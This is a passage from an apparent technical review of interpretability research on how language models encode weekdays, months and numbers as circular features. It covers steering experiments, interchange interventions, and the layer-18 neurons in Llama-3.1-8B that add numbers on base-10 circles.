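The steps might also arise because the vocabulary has seven separate day names. To check this, the researchers excluded 14 weekday tokens from the model's predictions. The effect shrank, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays. The day names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully account for it.

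### Why the choice of layer matters

Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response when they steered at layer 28, so much of the apparent conflict with Wurgaft and colleagues comes from where each group intervened. To check this, they repeated their measurements on the other group's arithmetic questions:

| | Weekday token, layer 2 | Answer position, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| What the position on the ring stands for | The day in the question | The day the model is about to name |
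| Layers left to process the change | Most of the network | Only a few |
| Response to steady movement | Steps | Smooth |

Gupta and colleagues found steps with both arithmetic questions and ordinary sentences when they steered the weekday token at layer 2. They had avoided arithmetic questions in their main experiment because these strongly favour weekday answers, which might create steps. Weekday tokens received 73.9% of the probability at the answer position of the arithmetic questions, but only 2.1% at the end of the ordinary sentences. Even so, the sensitivity along the ring was 3.56 times higher between days with the arithmetic questions, close to the 3.71 for ordinary sentences.

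An experiment on GPT-2 Large in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) suggests how the steps develop. The researchers gradually changed one activation into another and followed the effect through the network. For some pairs of texts, the output stayed nearly constant, changed suddenly, and then stayed nearly constant again. The plateaus were flatter and the jump was sharper when more layers lay between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect.

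A smooth response at layer 28 is therefore compatible with a stepped response at layer 2. The smooth response shows that the last few layers turn a position on the answer ring into gradually changing probabilities, but not that the earlier layers, which process the day in the question, treat that day as a continuous quantity.

### Looking for meaning between the days

The arcs between days could still represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved Mistral 7B's activation towards Monday, and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday. If the angle increased steadily with time, a full day would span the gap between neighbouring weekdays, so the earliest and latest hours should lie about 25 degrees either side of the day's average.

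Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, which is far short of that. The model does represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours in their prompts lay outside the weekday plane.

They also tested whether the position on the ring affects the hour the model predicts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. On a continuous clock, half a day would be 12 hours, but the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move off the ring, in a direction that separates early from late times, changed it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other, which shows that moves of this size were large enough to change the predicted hour. A random move of the same size had almost no effect.

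A point between Monday and Tuesday could instead represent uncertainty about which day is right. This would fit the gradual shift in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues saw. Gupta and colleagues tested this interpretation with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became less certain, activations mostly moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. At an even split between the two days, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the wording was certain about one day.

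The result was clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days lie too close together to separate cleanly. The measurement also had to be made at the final full stop, after the model had read both days. In ordinary text, the ring is clearest at the weekday token and shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later tokens, so this test is less direct than the one for time of day.

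Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, the word "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. But these words may be additional separate states, so finding one meaningful point on an arc doesn't show that every point on it has a meaning.

### Whole days and fractions of a day

The claim that a component shifts each weekday by one day requires only seven inputs and seven outputs. It can still hold given everything Gupta and colleagues found, because a move by a whole number of days ends at a real day's centroid. On the arithmetic questions, their whole-day moves at the weekday token gave the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14.

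The claim that a component performs a continuous rotation is stronger, because it requires T(θ) = θ + c to hold at every angle. It means little unless the model produces or uses angles between the days. For example, two hypothetical MLP layers could both shift the day by one, but the first rotates its input while the second rounds it to the nearest day before shifting it. Their outputs differ only for angles between the days.

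| Input, in days after Monday | Output of the rotating layer | Output of the rounding layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.4° (Tuesday) | 51.4° (Tuesday) |
| 0.25 | 64.3° | 51.4° (Tuesday) |
| 0.75 | 90.0° | 102.9° (Wednesday) |
| 1 | 102.9° (Wednesday) | 102.9° (Wednesday) |

A test on evenly spaced points around the circle would give the rounding layer an average error of about 13 degrees, even though the layer shifts every real weekday correctly. That error is evidence against the claim that the layer performs a continuous rotation, but not against the claim that it shifts weekdays by one day. Rounding might help the model by removing small deviations caused by the surrounding words.

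An attention head is linear when its attention weights are fixed, so testing the points in between adds almost no information. The head's output will change smoothly along the circle regardless of how the rest of the model treats the circle.

Continuous quantities suit this test better than days of the week, because researchers can prompt a model with an intermediate value and compare the natural activation with the steered one. They can do this for temperature, for example, but not for a point between Monday and Tuesday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B between average activations for neighbouring ranges of temperature and hue.

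In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a model that was predicting numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. They wanted to move the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. Moving in a straight line towards the activation for a mean of 700 reached 500, but made the predictions much too spread out. Moving along the fitted curve kept them close to the intended distribution. The correct result at the intermediate point is known in this experiment, unlike in the one with weekday arcs.

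### Correct answers for the wrong reason

A component can also pass a test between the days by using a computation it never performs on real inputs. Suppose we add neurons to the rounding layer that stay at zero for all seven weekdays and activate only between them. These neurons could correct the rounding and make the layer look like a perfect rotation. The test result would then depend on neurons the model doesn't use when it processes real weekdays.

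*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes an illusion much like the one in *Parasite Features*, except that the direction controlling the output is normally inactive.

Interventions easily create unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for most shapes of data, swapping single coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce unnatural ones. On the weekday circle, combining Monday's cosine with Wednesday's sine gives a point 1.4 times as far from the centre as any real day. Its angle is 44 degrees, so a probe that uses only the angle would output something close to Tuesday. Grant and colleagues consider such departures harmless if they don't affect later layers, but misleading if they activate pathways that the model doesn't normally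 use.

Staying close to natural activations doesn't solve the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could switch them on. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off again to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than guessing at identifying those interventions.

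Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each neuron in those layers to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This detected most hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

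In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one experiment on subject-verb agreement, where the researchers had deliberately kept the search away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. This dependence may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but it is more likely with methods that search for a direction that produces the desired answer.

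The same check would work for a weekday component. A researcher could record each later neuron's range of activations over the seven real days, move the component's output to a point between two days, and test whether the effect remains when each neuron is kept within its recorded range.

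## MLP layers that add numbers, months and weekdays

To answer "What month is six months after August?", a model has to combine "six" and "August". An attention head with fixed attention weights can't compute the products needed to add two angles, so researchers have looked for this kind of addition in MLP layers. They found good evidence of it in two language models, but the layer they studied most closely adds ordinary numbers rather than rotating the circle of months.

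### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They proposed that the activation at the token for a number a is approximately

h(a) = C B(a), where B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)).

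The four periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix C turns the nine entries of B(a) into an activation. With one period, the points would form a helix, which goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line. With four periods, each number has a position on four circles. For example, 17 is at 180 degrees on the circle with period 2, 144 degrees for period 5, 252 degrees for period 10 and 61.2 degrees for period 100.

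To fit C, they reduced the activations to 100 dimensions and used linear regression. They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because GPT-J's activations had spikes there in their Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at each period. They also chose a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10.

A spike alone is weak evidence that a model can use a period. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. They also trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by a period from its embedding, and scored the probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). At period 10, an LSTM, an older kind of network, had a larger spike than a transformer, but its probe stayed at chance while the transformer's scored 85.

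A spike depends only on the average position of each group of numbers, such as those ending in 4. Suppose a network places each number on a line, at its last digit plus B times its number of tens. The average positions for neighbouring last digits are one unit apart for any B, so the spike doesn't depend on B. But when B is 1, the numbers 5 and 14 are both at position 5, so their last digits can't be distinguished from this position.

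Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the helix inside the models. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's prediction for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. It rose by 6.13 when they used the nine directions of greatest variation instead of the helix, and by only 3.09 when they used a polynomial with nine terms.

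The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, and it stopped working when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting. Both tests are good controls for overfitting. However, the helix doesn't completely describe a number, because it did worse than the directions of greatest variation on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

### Moving, combining and reading in GPT-J

GPT-J produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about both numbers must reach that token. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum, a + b, described the activations there well. At some layers, this helix preserved more of the activations' effect on the answer than their 27 directions of greatest variation did.

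To find which components produced this helix, they measured each component's total effect on the answer and its direct effect, which excludes anything that passes through later components. They also replaced each component's output with the best-fitting helices for a, b or a + b and checked how much of the effect remained.

| Role | Main components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a and b to the last token | 11 attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14 | They attend to the two numbers, and later MLP layers use their output |
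| Combining them | MLP layers 14–18, perhaps with 4 heads | The helix for a + b fits their outputs increasingly well |
| Turning the sum into an answer | MLP layers 19–27 and 5 heads, mostly in layers 24–26 | More of their effect on the answer is direct |

An MLP layer whose output fits the sum might only have copied it from an earlier layer, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined the neurons' inputs. They selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and found that GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems when they replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They modelled each selected neuron's input as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b.

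A neuron's input is a weighted sum of what the layer reads, so apart from small effects of normalisation, it can contain a wave in a + b only if the layer already reads that wave. The neurons' inputs depended mainly on a and b separately in layers 14 to 18, and mainly on a + b from layer 19 onwards. Combined with the outputs, this is good evidence that layers 14 to 18 together build the sum.

Kantamneni and Tegmark do not show that any single MLP layer adds two angles. The helix for a + b emerges gradually over five layers, and they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, as the Clock algorithm does in small networks. When they replaced the neurons' real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. But the waves included terms in a + b, so this tests what input the neurons receive,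 not how the model computed the sum.

GPT-J's errors are consistent with it representing numbers on circles. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers ten apart have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle with period 100 and the straight line separate them.

The evidence for the other two models is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark inferred that these models use the same algorithm because the helix for a + b also fits their last-token activations. The fit was worse in Llama-3.1-8B, and they suggested that that model's different kind of MLP layer might allow other methods.

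### Months without a month circle

Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle at the token where a month appears. It might answer "six months after August" by moving halfway round that circle. Small networks trained on modular addition do something similar, using circles that fit their training modulus.

Feucht and colleagues tested this hypothesis on months, weekdays and hours, with ordinary addition for comparison. The model's accuracy on months gave an early reason to doubt it. With January as 1, the model correctly answered every month question whose sum was at most 12, but only 55.0% of those with a larger sum. If the model simply rotated the months around a circle, passing December would be no harder than passing June. Some of the difference in accuracy comes from the larger offsets, which went up to 24 months. For offsets of up to 12 months, the published totals still imply an accuracy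 of about two-thirds on questions that pass December.

To find where the model combines its inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, restricted to linear subspaces. For each variable, such as the starting month, the search looks for a matrix R with perpendicular unit columns such that replacing

h with h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h)

changes the answer as if only that variable had changed. Here h is the last-token activation for one prompt and h′ is the activation for another. Suppose h comes from "two months after April" and h′ from "six months after October". Replacing the starting month should change the answer from June to December.

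The table shows how often such swaps, made just before or just after the MLP in layer 18, gave the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues call this MLP "MLP 18".

| Task | Starting value, before MLP 18 | Offset, before MLP 18 | Result, after MLP 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

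The success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower after MLP 18 than before it. The starting month may still be in the residual stream, but changing it no longer has the same effect, presumably because later layers use the result instead. Only MLP 18 lies between the two measurements, so the drop is strong evidence that it does much of the combining.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the answer's circle in the five directions along which the last-token activations vary most. They could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, several layers past where they had located the result with the swaps. They could have missed a faint circle outside those directions. Still, a model that rotated the month circle at layer 18 should have had a circle for the answer at that layer.

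### Six months after August is 14

If the model works out six months after August by treating August as 8, it should compute 6 + 8 = 14 before it reaches February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the result from a month question into an unrelated addition problem, replacing only the part of the activation that lay in the result subspaces for the two tasks. When they copied the result for six months after August into a problem such as 2 + 3, the model tended to answer 14.

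The transfer gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. These answers may occur because month questions never involve sums above 100, so the model does not have to specify the hundreds digit. The intervention never raised the probability of a month name.

The transfer between tasks is better evidence than the success rates in the table, because the search for each subspace selected directions that produced the right answers on one task, and the test pairs involved the same twelve months as the training pairs. Neither search selected directions for their ability to transfer between tasks.

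The transfer also worked in the opposite direction. Inserting 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February. For months, the model's accuracy after the transfer was close to its normal accuracy, and for all three cyclic tasks it was at least 40%. The model can compute the right sum and still give the wrong month. When it got a month question wrong, copying the result into an addition problem gave the right sum in 63% of cases. For example, the right sum for "twenty months after October" is 30.

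For weekdays, however, the transfers worked consistently only if Monday counted as 5, four more than expected, and Feucht and colleagues could not explain why. They measured this offset by copying weekday results into addition problems, then used the same offset to predict transfers in the other direction. This is better than choosing a new offset for each experiment. But in another experiment, the best labels started with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2.

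These two sets of labels may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the following Monday is 12. The second experiment used only periods 2, 5 and 10, which can't distinguish 10, 11 and 12 from 0, 1 and 2. This would explain the disagreement between the labels, but not the original shift of four.

### Steering with periods 2, 5 and 10

In the second experiment, Feucht and colleagues tested the number circles directly by training linear probes on addition problems to predict the sine and cosine of the sum at each period from 1 to 150. They concentrated on periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to month, weekday and hour questions, they also found circles with base-10 periods.

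The researchers then used the probes to change the model's answer. In "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7. To make it 6, they moved the layer-18 activation to 216 degrees at period 10, 72 degrees at period 5 and 0 degrees at period 2, with similar changes at periods 20 and 50. This should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, the probability moved to the intended month, weekday or hour. The probes were not trained on these tasks, so the result is good evidence that the tasks share their number features.

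However, the researchers had to move each activation to ten times its usual distance from the centre of each circle. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. Such large changes could activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, so the transfers between tasks, which used changes of natural size, are more convincing. The steering results also varied between prompts, succeeding for most targets in "Seven months after January" but largely failing in "Three months after January".

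### Twenty-eight neurons

An MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B is gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of the same activation. For an activation h, a neuron adds

SiLU(g · h) (u · h) d

to the residual stream. The vectors g and u determine the two readings, and d is the direction in which the neuron writes. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If g reads the starting hour and u reads the offset, the neuron multiplies a feature of one by a feature of the other, which is the kind of product that adding angles requires.

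Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 that write at least partly into the subspace for the result of an addition. They kept a neuron if the part of d inside this subspace was more than 0.4 times as long as d. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. The neurons selected in the same way for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except for one neuron for hours.

Each neuron responded periodically to the sum, and its output direction overlapped most with the plane for the same period. One period-5 neuron's gate responded to starting hours that were multiples of 5, while its other reading responded to offsets with remainder 1 after division by 5. It therefore suits questions such as one hour after 15:00 or six hours after 10:00, where the sum is 16. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two readings this way on the hours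 task. The others mixed both inputs in both readings, as all 28 did for ordinary addition.

Neurons compute a sum jointly. Those for one period each write a vector in the same plane, and these vectors add up to one that points approximately to the answer. In the period-5 plane, for example, each unit takes up 72 degrees. For "four hours after 18:00", the starting hour, 18, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so it is at 216 degrees. The offset, 4, is at 288 degrees. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after removing a full turn, which encodes 2. This matches the correct answer, 22, which also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

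| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Remainder encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2 |

In the real model, the neurons' arrows at these four periods pointed in the right directions. When Feucht and colleagues changed the starting hour and kept the offset fixed, the combined period-5 arrow turned roughly as it should. This is close to an equivariance test on one input, using the neurons' output rather than the whole residual stream.

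The four remainders don't fully determine the answer, because they are the same for 2, 22 and 42. The neurons for periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this prompt, so the model must get the rough size of the answer from somewhere else, such as other neurons or information already in the residual stream.

Ablations confirmed that the 28 neurons matter:

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 active in this MLP | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
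|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

With only the 28 neurons active, most of the additional errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods. They chose the selection cut-off by eye.

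Reversing the signs did more damage than removing the neurons, as one would expect if the neurons write positions on circles. Reversal would move each position to the opposite side of its circle, which is five away at period 10 and halfway between two numbers at period 5. Later layers would then get conflicting information from the circles, not just too little.

The short periods are useful because they separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle at period 100 but on opposite sides at period 2. Feucht and colleagues set just two neurons to zero, one that responds to sums of an even and an odd number and one that responds to sums of two even numbers. Probability then moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

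### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. These layers could combine several circles or use something like a lookup table. They probably don't just rotate a circle or multiply its angle. Multiplying an angle by m changes a circle of period P into one of period P/m, so reaching the 12-month circle would require a period that is a multiple of 12, and none of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 is.

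The model's errors are consistent with it using a lookup table. Its accuracy was 100% for month sums up to 12, 68.1% for sums from 13 to 24, and 30.8% for sums from 25 to 36. It also did poorly when asked explicitly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24, so it may not have a general method for finding them.

### Do other models add this way?

The 28 neurons belong to one layer of one model, but related models also reuse their arithmetic neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three other Llama 3 models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code. In each model, a small set of MLP neurons contributed in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run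 into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

A repair shows that later layers can use these neurons' output in either format. It doesn't prove that the neurons caused the original failure, because the copied activations may already have contained the answer.

Naganna and colleagues describe the neurons as a "bag of heuristics", a term from earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues. In this account, each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result that falls within a certain range or has a particular remainder, and the combined output of many neurons favours the right answer. At the level of single neurons, this is compatible with Feucht and colleagues' findings, since a period-5 neuron also detects remainders. The accounts differ over whether the neurons' outputs combine into a position on a circle, and testing this requires looking at the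 whole group.

Number circles seem to matter much less in some models than in others. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma4-12B, a model that reads both text and images. In each model, they found a subspace that controlled the answer to arithmetic problems, then kept only its 11 directions closest to the Fourier features. These directions recovered about 84% of the subspace's effect in Llama but only about 23% in Gemma. Steering with the Fourier features alone made the intended number the top answer in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance.

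Even the 84% figure may overstate the role of the circles. The 11 directions were the closest available to the Fourier features, but the squared cosine of their angle to these features averaged only 0.131. The models may also differ partly because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama writes each number up to 999 as a single token.

### A rotation that no component performs

The month results show how easily a fitted rotation could mislead. Suppose someone takes correctly answered questions about "six months after" each month. They average the activations at the starting month's token, average the late-layer activations at the last token for each answer, and fit a rotation from the first set of averages to the second.

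Both sets form circles in calendar order. If the months are evenly spaced and January is at 0 degrees, August is at 210 degrees and February is at 30. A half turn moves August to February and each of the other months to its answer. A rotation could therefore fit very well, even though MLP 18 adds 8 and 6 on number circles and no one has found a component that rotates the month circle. Feucht and colleagues did not fit this rotation, so the expectation that it would fit well is an inference from the two circles and the model's correct answers.

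Many of the usual checks would not reveal the mistake. The rotation correctly describes the task, so any network that has both circles and answers correctly would pass them. A rotation fitted to ten months would predict the other two, and shuffling the months would make the fit worse. The rotation for adding three months, followed by the one for adding six, would match the one for adding nine. The vocabulary would provide independent labels for the answers. Moving the starting month along its circle would also change the answer as predicted, because the network would then be adding a different number. Engels and colleagues saw the answer change this way in similar experiments.

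The fit also spans many layers. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, steered Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on month, weekday and clock questions. Changing the starting month at its own token worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the answer at the last token worked mainly in the last third. A rotation fitted from one stage to the other therefore compares the start and end of a long computation rather than the input and output of one component.

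Juan and colleagues fitted a useful rotation that no component performs. In Gemma, directions that controlled the answers to text problems recovered only part of the possible effect on the same problems shown as images. For matching operations, recovery averaged 53.2% across text-to-image and image-to-text transfer. The researchers then took the difference between the activations for two answers in each format, and fitted a rotation and a change of scale to map one format's differences onto the other's. This map raised recovery to 91.4% on problems left out of the fit. But the text and image activations came from separate runs, so no component could have read one and written the other. The researchers present the rotation as a relation between two ways of representing numbers.

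To expose the false month rotation, one can compare questions that have the same answer but different sums:

| Question | Sum | Answer on the month circle | Sum on the period-10 circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month after February | 3 | March, 60° | 108° |
| Seven months after August | 15 | March, 60° | 180° |

If MLP 18 wrote only a position on the month circle, its result would be the same for two month questions with the same answer, and copying either result into an addition problem would produce the same number. Feucht and colleagues found that when the two questions had different sums, the copied results always led to different numbers, such as 3 and 15. The result must therefore contain more than the answer month.

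A model could compute the sum and rotate the month circle at the same time, so the test works best alongside a check of the component's own input and output. For MLP 18, this means looking for the month circle at the last token, where the layer acts, rather than at the earlier token, where the circle is easy to find.
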